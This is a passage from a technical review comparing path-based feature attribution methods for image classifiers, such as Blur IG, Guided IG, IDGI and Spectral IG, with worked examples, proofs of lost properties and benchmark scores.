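which counts a given change in probability as longer when the probability is small. Taking the square root of every probability turns the distributions into points on a sphere, where the shortest paths are arcs of great circles. With two classes and a prediction of 99%, the halfway point of the geodesic to 50% is 82%, whereas plain averaging gives 74.5%.

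The algorithm divides this arc into waypoints and changes the photograph step by step so that the model's prediction follows them. Limits on each step keep the prediction and the image from changing too fast, and a smoothness term discourages speckled changes. The method then sums the gradients of the class score along the resulting images. The search can stop before the prediction becomes uniform, so the attributions explain the change from whatever image it reached.

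In tests on six ImageNet networks, FRInGe did best on magnitude aligned scoring, which checks whether the size of the attributions matches the change in the network's confidence as pixels are restored. It led ten other methods on five of the networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597 against 0.577 for Blur IG, with overlapping 95% intervals. Blur IG did better on ordinary insertion (0.563 against 0.492) and on deletion, where lower is better (0.096 against 0.130). Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur IG benefits because the tests also remove pixels by blurring. Without the smoothness terms, FRInGe's maps were sparser but scored worse, so part of its performance comes from an assumption about what images look like rather than from the geometry.

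### Paths from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic image by removing a little at a time. *Denoising Diffusion Path* uses such a model to build an attribution path, DDPath. Salek and Enguehard describe the path as a series of straight pieces between intermediate images that stay near the training data.

The early images of a denoising process are mostly noise, however. A diffusion model is trained on images at every noise level, but the classifier being explained may never have been trained on images this noisy. *DAM* (2024), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, warns that gradients from such samples may be biased. Its algorithm uses an additional classifier for noisy inputs to guide the generation.

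In Diffusion IG, Kim, Lee and Choi (2026) train the diffusion model on paths instead of photographs. The training paths come from a stick-breaking process, which breaks a random piece off a stick, then a random piece off what is left, and so on. The pieces add up to the whole stick, so they can serve as the step sizes of a path from baseline to input. Users can steer the generation of new paths towards a chosen property. Kim, Lee and Choi report that the method matches or outperforms existing path methods. Since the training paths are random, any preference for realistic images would have to come from the steering.

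### Whether realism explains the gains

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) come close to testing whether unrealistic images are the main source of noise. If they were, a method that deliberately used them should do badly. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images and averages the network's output over the cloud. The cloud starts as pure noise and narrows around the photograph, and the attributions add up to the change in the average output. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, Reveal-IG came first or second on every reported measure and did especially well on those that use the sign of the attributions.

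Averaging may help because it dilutes isolated features of the output. In a two-dimensional example, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a circle around the baseline. When the bump crossed the straight-line path, the integrated gradients attribution changed sharply, even though the bump was far from the input being explained. Reveal-IG's attribution changed less. A realistic path could also reduce this kind of noise by missing the bump, so better scores for a realistic path don't show that realism was the reason.

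A generative model also adds its own errors to the explanation. Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark that the VAE fails to reproduce. With manifold-aligned Guided IG, the watermark is missing from every decoded image and appears only in the final jump. The algorithm computes the gradient for that jump at the last decoded image, so if the network starts to respond only once the watermark is partly visible, the gradient is zero and the watermark gets no credit. A completeness check could reveal that something was missing, but not what. Manifold IG has a more basic problem. According to Salek and Enguehard, it requires retraining the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions, so it explains a different network from the original.

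Users also sometimes need to know how the network behaves on unrealistic inputs. A camera can send dark frames or dead pixels, and an attacker can choose images that no training set contains. The network returns an output for any array of numbers, even though Kim and colleagues call a classifier's behaviour off the manifold "undefined", and someone has to deal with that output when it is wrong. Leaving such inputs out is reasonable if the user only wants to know how the network tells one ordinary photograph from another, though a path from a black image still starts with an unrealistic input.

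## Keeping the straight line and reweighting its steps

Blur IG, Guided IG, AGI and the paths through realistic inputs all change the images between the baseline and the photograph. Other methods keep the straight line and change only the weights of the gradients along it. They are a useful control because if the map becomes cleaner when the network is given the same images, the path can't have been the only cause of the noise.

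Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, write the simplest version as

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $g(\alpha)$ is the weight of the step at $\alpha$. Setting $g = 1$ everywhere gives integrated gradients. Left-IG, the truncated version that Miglani and colleagues tested, has $g = 1$ up to the cut point and 0 after it. The weight is the same for every pixel, so it can favour one step over another but can't change how a single step divides its credit. The attributions add up to $\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$, which generally differs from the change in output unless $g = 1$.

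### Weighting steps by how fast the output changes

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) weights each step by the directional derivative, $g = dF/d\alpha$. A step counts more the faster the output rises on it, and not at all if the output doesn't change. Walker, Jha and colleagues designed IDG to remove the gradients that saturation adds (*Integrated Decision Gradients*, 2023).

Suppose an object pixel A and a background pixel B both go from 0 to 1 in five steps of 0.2. Since both move at speed 1, $dF/d\alpha$ is the sum of their gradients.

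| Step | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | $dF/d\alpha$ | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients sums each gradient column and multiplies by 0.2, which gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. B, the background pixel, gets the larger attribution although A drove most of the rise, because each flat step subtracts 0.2 from A and adds 0.2 to B. IDG first multiplies each gradient by $dF/d\alpha$, so A gets $0.2\,(3\times 4 + 1\times 1) = 2.6$ and B gets $0.2\,(1 \times 4) = 0.8$. Left-IG, with its cutoff after the second step, gives A 0.8 and B 0.2.

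The IDG attributions sum to 3.4, but the output rises by 1. In general they sum to $\int_0^1 (dF/d\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$, so completeness fails. Walker and colleagues claim that it holds whenever the output never falls along the line. Their proof changes the variable of integration from $\alpha$ to the output and treats the result as a path integral. A correct change of variable would also change each pixel's speed, which would give back ordinary integrated gradients. The function $F = 2x$ is a counterexample to their claim, because its output rises by 2 from 0 to 1 but IDG gives 4. Rescaling the map would restore the total without changing the pixel ranking, so the problem doesn't show up in insertion and deletion scores.

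IDG also needs many samples where the output changes. In one of the paper's examples, the logit climbs to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line, where only about ten of 50 evenly spaced steps would fall. Walker and colleagues therefore run the network on 50 evenly spaced images to find where the logit rises, then distribute 50 gradient computations in proportion to the rise. This puts 31 of them in the first fifth.

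Each gradient counts only for the stretch of line it represents, so sampling a stretch more densely should not in itself favour it. But the algorithm rounds the number of samples, so an interval with less than 1% of the rise gets none and drops out, which means the sampling also acts as a truncation. By contrast, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) changes where the samples lie but not their weights, and aims to compute the same integral more accurately.

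A test on a ResNet-101 separates the two parts of IDG. Weighting alone raised DiffID from 0.346 to 0.411, adaptive sampling alone raised it to 0.386, and both together raised it to 0.476. Walker and colleagues also compared IDG with other paths on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the ResNet-101 scores:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | DiffID | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 | 0.317 | 0.498 |
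| Left-IG | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.387 | 0.522 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 | 0.392 | 0.559 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.172 | 0.389 | 0.609 |
| IDG | 0.592 | 0.108 | 0.484 | 0.638 |

IDG had the best result on all four measures in the paper, for all three networks. Left-IG is a simpler control that only stops early. Its DiffID nearly matches those of Guided IG and AGI on this network and exceeds both on the other two. However, Guided IG and AGI score clearly higher than Left-IG on SIC, so stopping early doesn't reproduce all their gains. The deletion test may also favour Left-IG and IDG, because it ends at their black baseline.

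Weighting can't help when the gradient points sideways while the output is rising. In the ridge example, the output rises at a constant rate, so every step has weight 1 and IDG gives $(3,-2)$, the same as integrated gradients. In principle the weighting also works along a Blur IG or Guided IG path, because the output has a rate of change there too. Walker and colleagues leave combining it with other methods to future work.

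### Weights fixed in advance

Kamalov and colleagues use the weight $g(\alpha) = e^{\alpha}$, which makes the last step count 2.7 times as much as the first. This gives more weight to the part of the line where the output has often levelled off. In the five-step example, the attributions are −0.32 for A and 1.60 for B.

They applied it to a network that grades dementia from brain scans and reported that the maps highlighted regions known to change with the disease. They gave no scores and no maps from ordinary integrated gradients for comparison. They also clipped the attributions at the 60th and 95th percentiles, which can remove speckle by itself, so the maps can't show whether the weighting helped.

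*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* reaches a similar weighting by a different argument. It draws baselines at random from the straight line, computes integrated gradients from each one to the photograph, and averages the results. A run that starts at position $s$ includes only the gradients after $s$, so the gradient at $\alpha$ is weighted by the share of baselines that lie before $\alpha$. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is $g(\alpha) = \alpha$, and a single weighted sum can replace the random draws.

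Neither method satisfies ordinary completeness, but path-sampled attributions still have a meaningful total, which is the output at the photograph minus the average output at the sampled baselines. In the five-step example, that average is 0.76, so the total is 0.24. A gets −0.28 and B gets 0.52, which explains the rise less well than the unweighted attributions do.

The paper favors the method because it cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third, since $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$. But the weighting also shrinks the attribution. For a linear function, the true gradient is constant and the average weight is 1/2, so the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value. The noise therefore grows by 15% relative to the attribution. The numerical tests use three functions of three features, one of them linear, and report the variance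 without adjusting for the smaller attributions.

Either weighting could multiply the steps of a Blur IG or Guided IG path. Neither paper tries this.

### Sharing each step by squared gradients

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, proposed, changes how each step divides its credit among the pixels. Let $d$ be the change in output over a step and $g_i$ the gradient for feature $i$ at its start. The feature receives

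$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\; d .$$

Any small step combines a movement along the gradient with one at right angles to it. The movement at right angles hardly changes the output, but it produces the large shares that cancel. IDGI keeps only the movement along the gradient, which gives the squared terms.

On a step where two features each increase by 0.1 and the gradient is $(3, -1)$, integrated gradients gives them 0.3 and −0.1, which sum to the output's rise of 0.2. IDGI divides this 0.2 in proportion to the squared gradients, 9 and 1, so the features get 0.18 and 0.02. The second feature gets positive credit even though its increase lowered the output.

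On each step, IDGI gives every feature with a non-zero gradient a share with the same sign as the output change. If the output falls, even a feature that was pushing it up gets a negative share. If the output rises on every step, no feature can end with a negative attribution. For $F = x_1 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, integrating the gradient along any path gives $(3,-1)$, but IDGI gives $(1,1)$.

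That example also shows that IDGI ignores how far each feature moves, since $x_1$ moves three times as far as $x_2$ but gets the same credit. Even a feature that doesn't move can receive credit. This allows black pixels to receive credit with a black baseline, but it also makes the baseline less meaningful as a comparison. The shares also depend on units. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of centimetres divides its gradient by 10 and its squared gradient by 100. This matters little for pixels, which usually share a scale, but could distort an explanation of a table that mixes ages and incomes.

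IDGI gives $(0.92, 0.08)$ in the five-step example. On the ridge function, it replaces $(3,-2)$ with about $(0.72, 0.28)$. This removes the large cancelling values, but the second feature still gets more than a quarter of the credit for an output that barely depends on it.

Completeness holds for any number of steps because the shares on each step add up to $d$, so users can't rely on it to detect that they took too few steps. This matters because IDGI is more sensitive to the step count than the methods it modifies. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, point out that moving along the gradient produces the change $d$ only to a first approximation, so the steps have to be small. On InceptionV3, going from 8 to 128 steps raised the insertion score by 0.224 for IDGI on the straight line, but by only 0.024 for ordinary integrated gradients. IDGI also loses linearity,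 as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### IDGI on the blur and guided paths

IDGI needs only a sequence of images, so it works on any path. Yang and colleagues added it to the straight line, Guided IG and Blur IG and tested the combinations on 11 ImageNet networks, with at least 33,000 photographs for each. The InceptionV3 results are typical of the gains:

| Path | Insertion, without → with IDGI | Localisation AUC, without → with IDGI | SIC, without → with IDGI |
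|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.348 → 0.478 | 0.679 → 0.811 | 0.087 → 0.294 |
| Guided IG | 0.368 → 0.460 | 0.664 → 0.799 | 0.061 → 0.286 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 → 0.446 | 0.696 → 0.790 | 0.171 → 0.232 |

IDGI improved all three paths on all 11 networks. Guided IG had the best insertion score of the three on eight networks without IDGI, but with IDGI the straight line had the best insertion score, localisation AUC and SIC on all 11. In these tests, the rule for sharing credit mattered more than the choice of path.

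Singhi and Kumari repeated the insertion and information-curve tests on ten of the networks, writing most of the test code themselves because the published code was incomplete. They largely confirmed the gains. On InceptionV3, for instance, IDGI raised the straight line's insertion score from 0.135 to 0.419. But it slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2 (from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2), and it lowered the straight line's SIC on ResNet152V2 from 0.260 to 0.240.

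They suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, may interfere with IDGI, but they did not test this. ResNet152V2 also has residual connections, and on that model IDGI raised Blur IG's insertion score from 0.140 to 0.377.

Their results also weaken the case for the straight line. With IDGI applied to all three paths, the straight line had the best insertion score on only six of the ten networks. On ResNet101V2 it scored 0.262, against 0.396 for Guided IG and 0.423 for Blur IG. Some of these differences may come from the software. Without IDGI, Blur IG scored 0.039 on VGG16 and 0.256 on VGG19, although the two networks are very similar. Yang and colleagues had measured 0.192 and 0.206. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the reversal on the ResNets is hard to interpret.

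Blur IG's step spacing may also make it combine poorly with IDGI. Singhi and Kumari observe that most of the sharpening happens in roughly the last tenth of the steps, so IDGI has almost no output change to distribute in the other steps.

IDGI maps also changed much less when the photographs were compressed slightly, but the change was measured as a raw squared error. IDGI avoids large cancelling values, so its maps tend to have smaller numbers, which partly explains the small error.

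### One formula for both rules

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* puts integrated gradients and IDGI into one formula. If $\delta F^{(k)}$ is the change in output on step $k$, the attribution is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta F^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i^{(k)} = 1 .$$

Integrated gradients uses weights approximately proportional to $g_i$, and IDGI uses weights proportional to $g_i^2$. For integrated gradients, the proportionality is exact for small steps if all features move equally far. Halfway along the ridge, where the gradient is $(4,-3)$, the weights are 4 and −3 for integrated gradients and 0.64 and 0.36 for IDGI.

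The paper's own method, ERIG, uses

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A small $\tau$ assigns almost all of the change to the feature with the largest gradient, and a large $\tau$ divides it almost evenly among the features. Among all weightings that put a given amount of emphasis on features with large squared gradients, this one has the highest entropy, so in that sense it is the most even.

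Completeness still holds because the weights sum to 1, but the dummy property fails because a feature with zero gradient still receives a share, since $e^0 = 1$. On the second step of the five-step example, with the paper's preferred $\tau = 3$, pixel B gets 42% of the change even though it has no influence on the output. Over all five steps, the result is about $(0.86, 0.14)$.

ERIG adds little to IDGI on insertion and deletion. The table shows the results for a ResNet-101. Overlap measures how closely the map, cut at fixed thresholds, matches a mask of the object.

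| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |
| ERIG with signs | 0.311 | 0.700 | 0.251 |

IDGI has the worst overlap score here, although it had the best localisation AUC in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The AUC uses only the pixels' ranking by attribution. The overlap score first scales the map to run from 0 to 1, so a few extreme pixels push all the others below the thresholds.

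ERIG's largest reported gain is in stability, where it is on average about 47 times better than the next-best method. Two of the three stability scores measure the absolute change in the map. If most squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, ERIG gives all pixels nearly equal attributions, so the map changes little because it hardly distinguishes between pixels. On the score that adjusts for the map's size, ERIG still leads on the ResNet-101, with 1.07 against 12.5 for Blur IG and 18.7 for IDGI (lower is better). The paper warns that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. ERIG's formula works with any path, but the main comparisons use only the straight line.

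In the last row of the table, each weight takes the sign of its gradient. The signed weights no longer sum to 1, so completeness no longer holds. Overlap with the object improved on all six networks, while insertion and deletion both got worse. The paper's explanation is that gradients on background pixels tend to change sign along the line and cancel, whereas those on the object keep their sign. A map scores well on insertion and deletion if it ranks sensitive pixels highly, whichever way they push the output. Some of IDGI's gain on these tests may therefore come from ignoring the direction of each pixel's influence rather than from removing noise.

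## What the paths keep and what they give up

Changing the path sacrifices formal properties, increases computing time, or does both. The table compares the main methods on five properties: completeness, the dummy property, implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry between two features. All the methods keep the dummy property. Gradient counts assume 200 steps unless a method sets its own number.

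| Method | Path starts from | Path depends on the model | Properties lost | Extra model | Gradients per image | Steps in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | Usually a black image | No | None | None | 200 | Yes |
| Blur IG | Blurred photograph | No | Symmetry | None | 200 | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Usually a black image | No | Symmetry | None | 200 | Yes |
| Guided IG | Usually a black image | Yes | Linearity | None | 200 | No |
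| AGI | Adversarial examples | Yes | Linearity, symmetry | None | Up to 800 | Only across false classes |
| IG² | Photograph altered to match a reference | Yes | Linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance | None, but needs reference images | About 4,000 | Only across references |
| Manifold-aligned Guided IG | Usually a black image | Yes | Linearity, symmetry | VAE | About two per step | Not while finding the path |
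| IDG | Black image | No, but the weights do | Completeness, linearity | None | 50 | Yes |
| IDGI on the straight line | Usually a black image | No, but the shares do | Linearity | None | 200 | Yes |

IG² loses implementation invariance because it uses the activations in the penultimate layer to choose its path. Two networks can compute the same function with different activations in that layer, and IG² may then take different paths. Guided IG keeps the property because, as Kapishnikov and colleagues point out, its rule uses only the function's gradients, which are the same for both networks. Sarpong and Commey, however, list the property as conditional for Guided IG.

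An adaptive path's steps must run in sequence, so the gradient counts understate how slow it is relative to a fixed path. Some published timings understate this too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports 1.21 seconds per image for its own method and 1.05 for the straight line, but those timings come from computing gradients one at a time. Batching would speed up both methods but not Guided IG. SAMP, which moves the most influential pixels first, needed 2,040 steps on average and took about 12 seconds.

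Anchors would make Guided IG easier to run in parallel, because both ends of each segment are known in advance. With 20 anchors, the path has 21 segments that could run at the same time, with about ten steps in sequence instead of 200.

### Completeness from different start points

Apart from IDG, every method in the table satisfies completeness, up to numerical error. But the totals are measured from different images, so they can't be compared directly. For AGI the total also depends on the number of false classes. Each search accounts for the drop in the true class's output $f^t$ between the photograph $x$ and one adversarial example $x^{(i)}$. Adding the maps for $k$ false classes gives

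$$\sum_j a_j \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f^t(x) - f^t(x^{(i)})\big) \;=\; k\, f^t(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} f^t(x^{(i)}).$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph a koala probability of 0.90, a black image 0.00 and a heavily blurred copy 0.05. Three adversarial searches end at images with koala probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The attributions then sum to:

- 0.90 on the straight line from black
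- 0.85 for Blur IG
- $3 \times 0.90 - 0.60 = 2.10$ for AGI.

Dividing the AGI total by three gives 0.70, the average drop in probability. This is on the same scale as the other two totals but measures something different. The koala probability was still between 0.10 and 0.30 at the adversarial examples, and AGI doesn't explain that remainder. A successful search can leave a probability of up to 0.5, because it stops as soon as the false class overtakes the true one.

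The AGI sum is approximate because the method multiplies each gradient by a fairly large step. In the earlier two-class model $\sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, steps of 0.05 give a total of 0.239, while the output falls by 0.244. That model is very smooth, and the error could be much larger for an image network, where one step moves every pixel at once. The sum is therefore worth checking against the change in output.

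The AGI paper and Zhu and colleagues both argue that adversarial examples settle the choice of baseline. These examples remove the choice between black and noise baselines, but the user now has to choose the false classes, and each class has its own start point and total attribution.

### Linearity on a path that depends on the model

Xu and colleagues justify path methods with Friedman's theorem, which requires linearity. An adaptive path can change with the function, so a method that uses one may not be linear, and the theorem would then not support it. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity, the main part of linearity, for further study. Sarpong and Commey list Guided IG as linear in their table of properties.

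A two-feature example shows that it isn't. The example uses the functions $x_1x_2$, $5x_1$ and their sum, with baseline $(0.01, 0)$ and input $(1,1)$.

| Function | Moves first in Guided IG | Guided IG | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $x_1$ | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| $5x_1$ | $x_2$ | (4.95, 0) | (4.95, 0) |
| The two maps added | | (4.95, 1) | (5.445, 0.505) |
| $x_1x_2 + 5x_1$ | $x_2$ | (5.94, 0.01) | (5.445, 0.505) |

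For $x_1x_2$ alone, $x_1$ moves first and gets zero attribution, as before. For the sum, the gradient at the baseline is $(5, 0.01)$, so $x_2$ moves first. Because $x_1$ is still at 0.01 during that move, $x_2$ gets an attribution of only 0.01. Then $x_1$ moves 0.99 at a slope of 6 and gets 5.94. The attributions are therefore $(5.94, 0.01)$, but linearity would require $(4.95, 1)$. Both pairs add up to 5.95, so a completeness check can't detect the failure of linearity.

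The added term $5x_1$ doesn't involve $x_2$, yet it removes almost all of $x_2$'s credit. Multiplying a function by a constant doesn't have this effect, because it scales all gradients by the same factor and preserves their order.

AGI fails for a similar reason. An ensemble that averages the outputs of two networks has its own decision boundary, so a search for an adversarial example on the ensemble generally ends at a different image from a search on either network. The ensemble's map therefore isn't the average of the two networks' maps.

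### Three claims about symmetry

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry, Sarpong and Commey say it doesn't, and the Spectral IG paper says adaptive paths don't guarantee it. Part of the disagreement is over what "symmetry" means.

Kapishnikov and colleagues use essentially the 2017 definition of symmetry, which concerns two interchangeable features with equal values at both ends of the path. In their proof, whenever two such features have equal values, their partial derivatives are also equal, so the rule selects both or neither. The features therefore change together along the whole path and receive equal attributions. The published pseudocode is consistent with this because it selects every feature whose gradient is at or below a cut-off, so it never separates tied features.

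The Guided IG paper adds that its symmetry result holds for a given function. The straight line is a single path that works for all symmetric functions, whereas Guided IG finds a new path for each, so the result doesn't conflict with the special status that the 2017 paper gives the straight line.

Sarpong and Commey state the same definition in their list of axioms. They deny the property because a path that depends on the gradients "is no longer permutation-equivariant", meaning that reordering the features would not reorder the attributions in the same way. But Guided IG ranks features by gradient and ignores their position, so it is also permutation-equivariant. They also reverse the rule, describing it as following the steepest partial derivative, when the original moves the features with the smallest. Even the reversed rule would treat tied features alike. Kapishnikov and colleagues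 are therefore right under the definition that both papers state.

The Spectral IG paper means something else by symmetry. It considers a spatial operation $T$, such as a reflection or a quarter turn, that never changes the network's output. If $T$ is applied to both photograph and baseline, the attribution map should undergo the same operation:

$$a(Tx', Tx) = T\,a(x', x).$$

The paper proves this for its own method and rightly says that AGI and IG² lack such a guarantee. AGI's path also follows the output of a false class, which may lack the symmetry, and AGI draws the false classes at random. Guided IG does have the property. If $F(Tx) = F(x)$ for every image, then applying $T$ to the image transforms the gradients, their ranking and the path in the same way.

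Spectral IG, for its part, fails the 2017 definition, although the paper says that it keeps all of integrated gradients' formal guarantees. Take a black baseline and a picture of four pixels,

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the output be the product of the two top pixels. Swapping them never changes the output, and they have equal values at both ends of the path, so each should get 0.5. But in the strongest singular component the top left pixel has the value 0.72 and the top right one 1.17. They therefore move at different speeds, and with the default overlap of 0.4 the attributions are 0.72 and 0.28. Blur IG can separate two such pixels in the same way, because their surroundings differ. For photographs this is hardly a defect if one accepts Xu and colleagues' view that the 2017 definition suits inputs without geometry.

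Guided IG's main weakness, which the definition of symmetry doesn't cover, is that its attributions can jump when the input or baseline changes slightly, although Sarpong and Commey's table lists the method as continuous. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, moving the input from $(1,1)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ changes the attributions from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 1.01)$. The proof of symmetry requires an exact tie, which is rare in real networks, and rounding errors on a graphics processor might break it.

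### Debugging, comparing and auditing models

Someone debugging a classifier usually wants to know which part of a photograph caused a wrong label, and Guided IG's loss of linearity matters little for a single map like that. It matters more when the user wants to know why the network chose "polecat" over "koala", because that depends on the difference between two scores. With a fixed path, the user can subtract one class's map from the other's, but Guided IG has to be run on the difference itself.

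Continuity is more important here. People often debug by editing the photograph slightly and looking at the new map. If a tiny edit can change the map substantially, the user may conclude that the edited pixels mattered when the edit only changed the order in which the features moved.

Adaptive paths are riskiest when they are used to compare two models. Let the first model be $x_1x_2$ and the second $x_1x_2 + 0.02x_1$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.02 in the unit square. From $(0.01, 0)$ to $(1,1)$, Guided IG gives attributions of $(0, 1)$ for the first and $(1.01, 0.01)$ for the second, so a reader could conclude that the two models rely on different features. The straight line gives $(0.495, 0.505)$ and $(0.515, 0.505)$, which differ only by the added term's contribution of about 0.02 to the first feature.

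Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between attribution methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path and other settings. They state this for two methods on one model, but it applies equally to one adaptive method on two models, because each model gets its own path. A user who prefers the guided path can compute it on the first model and integrate both models' gradients along it. In this example, that gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0.02, 1)$. This fix is harder to apply to AGI, because the images where its path starts are also specific to one model.

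Someone else must be able to repeat an audit, so for the straight line the auditor needs to record the baseline, the output being explained and the number of steps. The auditor must also record the list of false classes for Pan and colleagues' method, the reference images for IG², and the exact VAE for manifold-aligned Guided IG. It is sensible to fix the path before seeing any maps. Changing the path can shift credit between features without changing the total, so a company allowed to choose the path afterwards could pick the explanation that suits it.

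Many audits concern tabular data, such as loan applications, where features have different units. Guided IG compares gradients across features, and their sizes depend on those units. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0.1, 0.2)$ to $(1,1)$, it gives attributions of $(0.90, 0.08)$. If the second feature is measured in a unit ten times as large, it runs from 0.02 to 0.1 and its gradient is ten times as steep. Guided IG then moves $x_1$ first, and the attributions become $(0.18, 0.80)$, although the model's predictions are the same. The straight-line path gives the same attributions in either unit. AGI also depends on units, because it moves every feature by the same numerical amount.

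The dummy property means that if a model ignores an applicant's age, every method in the table gives age an attribution of zero. An auditor can therefore conclude from a nonzero attribution that the model uses age, but can't conclude from a zero that the model ignores it. In earlier examples, both Guided IG and the straight line gave zero to features on which the output depended. If the attribution is zero, the auditor has to change the age for many applicants and rerun the model to find out whether it uses age.

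## Do other paths improve faithfulness or mainly sharpness?

Most of the evidence so far comes from papers that introduce a path and test it on their own choice of networks, photographs and settings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also introduces a path, but it compares ten methods under one protocol, on three photo datasets and three networks. In its ImageNet tests, nearly all the alternative paths score higher than the straight line. Much of that lead shrinks or reverses when the start point, the replacement for missing pixels or the dataset changes.

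### Ten methods under one protocol

The datasets are ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs) and Oxford 102 Flower (102 species), and the networks are ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3. The table gives each method's DiffID, averaged here over the three networks. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at the photograph by the pixel values and uses no path. The table omits the two methods that move through the codes of a VAE because they scored about the same as the straight line.

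| Method | Pet | Flower | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| IG | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| AGI | 0.354 | 0.078 | 0.202 |
| IG² | 0.472 | 0.107 | 0.248 |
| Guided IG | 0.398 | 0.236 | 0.278 |
| SAMP | 0.492 | 0.276 | 0.293 |
| Blur IG | 0.565 | 0.277 | 0.328 |
| Spectral IG | 0.569 | 0.286 | 0.365 |

For InceptionV3 on ImageNet, integrated gradients, which uses a straight path, scores 0.192, AGI 0.217, Guided IG 0.303, Blur IG 0.347 and Spectral IG 0.378. This ranking doesn't hold on the other datasets. On the flowers dataset, also with InceptionV3, AGI scores 0.079 and integrated gradients 0.255. On the pets dataset with VGG16, Guided IG scores 0.471 and integrated gradients 0.526. Across all nine dataset-network pairs, AGI averages 0.211, the same as gradient × input, which needs only one gradient.

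AGI's worst result is 0.014, for ResNet18 on the flowers. If both halves of the test replace missing pixels in the same way, a random ranking would score about zero, so AGI's ranking would be barely better than random. IG²'s score also drops sharply on the flowers. Both methods find their start point by a gradient search, and the comparison used the same search settings for every collection. For AGI, these were at most 15 steps of 0.05 towards each of ten false classes. Settings that work on ImageNet may not suit a network fine-tuned on flowers, so the low scores could come from the search rather than from adversarial paths in general.

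The methods also start from different images. Integrated gradients, Guided IG and Spectral IG use a black baseline here, and the others use their own starting points. *IG2* criticizes Blur IG's starting image because it depends only on the photograph and carries no information about other classes. That is a reason to compare the photograph with a different image, but it doesn't make the attributions from a blurred image wrong. A ranking of the methods therefore mixes the effect of the path with the effect of the starting image.

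The number of steps also varied, with most methods using 200 and SAMP about 2,000. Singhi and Kumari found that too few steps hurt some methods more than others. For InceptionV3, going from 8 to 128 steps raised the area under the Accuracy Information Curve by 0.124 for Blur IG and by 0.033 for integrated gradients. Most of the gain came by 64 steps, so the step count matters more for runs with few steps than for the comparison above.

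The choice of output to explain affects the score more than the choice of path. When the Spectral IG paper explained the logit instead of the softmax probability, Spectral IG's DiffID fell in all nine settings, by 0.129 on average, which is more than its average lead of 0.119 over the straight line. The order of the methods reportedly stayed the same, but scores from studies that explain different outputs can't be compared directly.

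All three networks are convolutional designs about a decade old. Spectral IG's overlap of 0.4 also looks close to the best value on the same photographs used in the comparison, although any value from 0.3 to 0.5 gives similar scores.

### Several paths from one start point

An appendix to the Spectral IG paper removes one of these differences by comparing three paths from the same three baselines. It reports DiffID for ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs.

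| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG scores 0.189 higher than the straight line when the baseline is black, 0.053 higher when it is the mean colour, and only 0.010 higher when it is the blurred photograph. Guided IG scores highest with the mean-colour baseline but lower than the straight line with the blurred one. Keeping the straight line and replacing the black baseline with a blurred one raises the score by 0.147, more than three quarters of the gain from keeping the black baseline and switching to Spectral IG.

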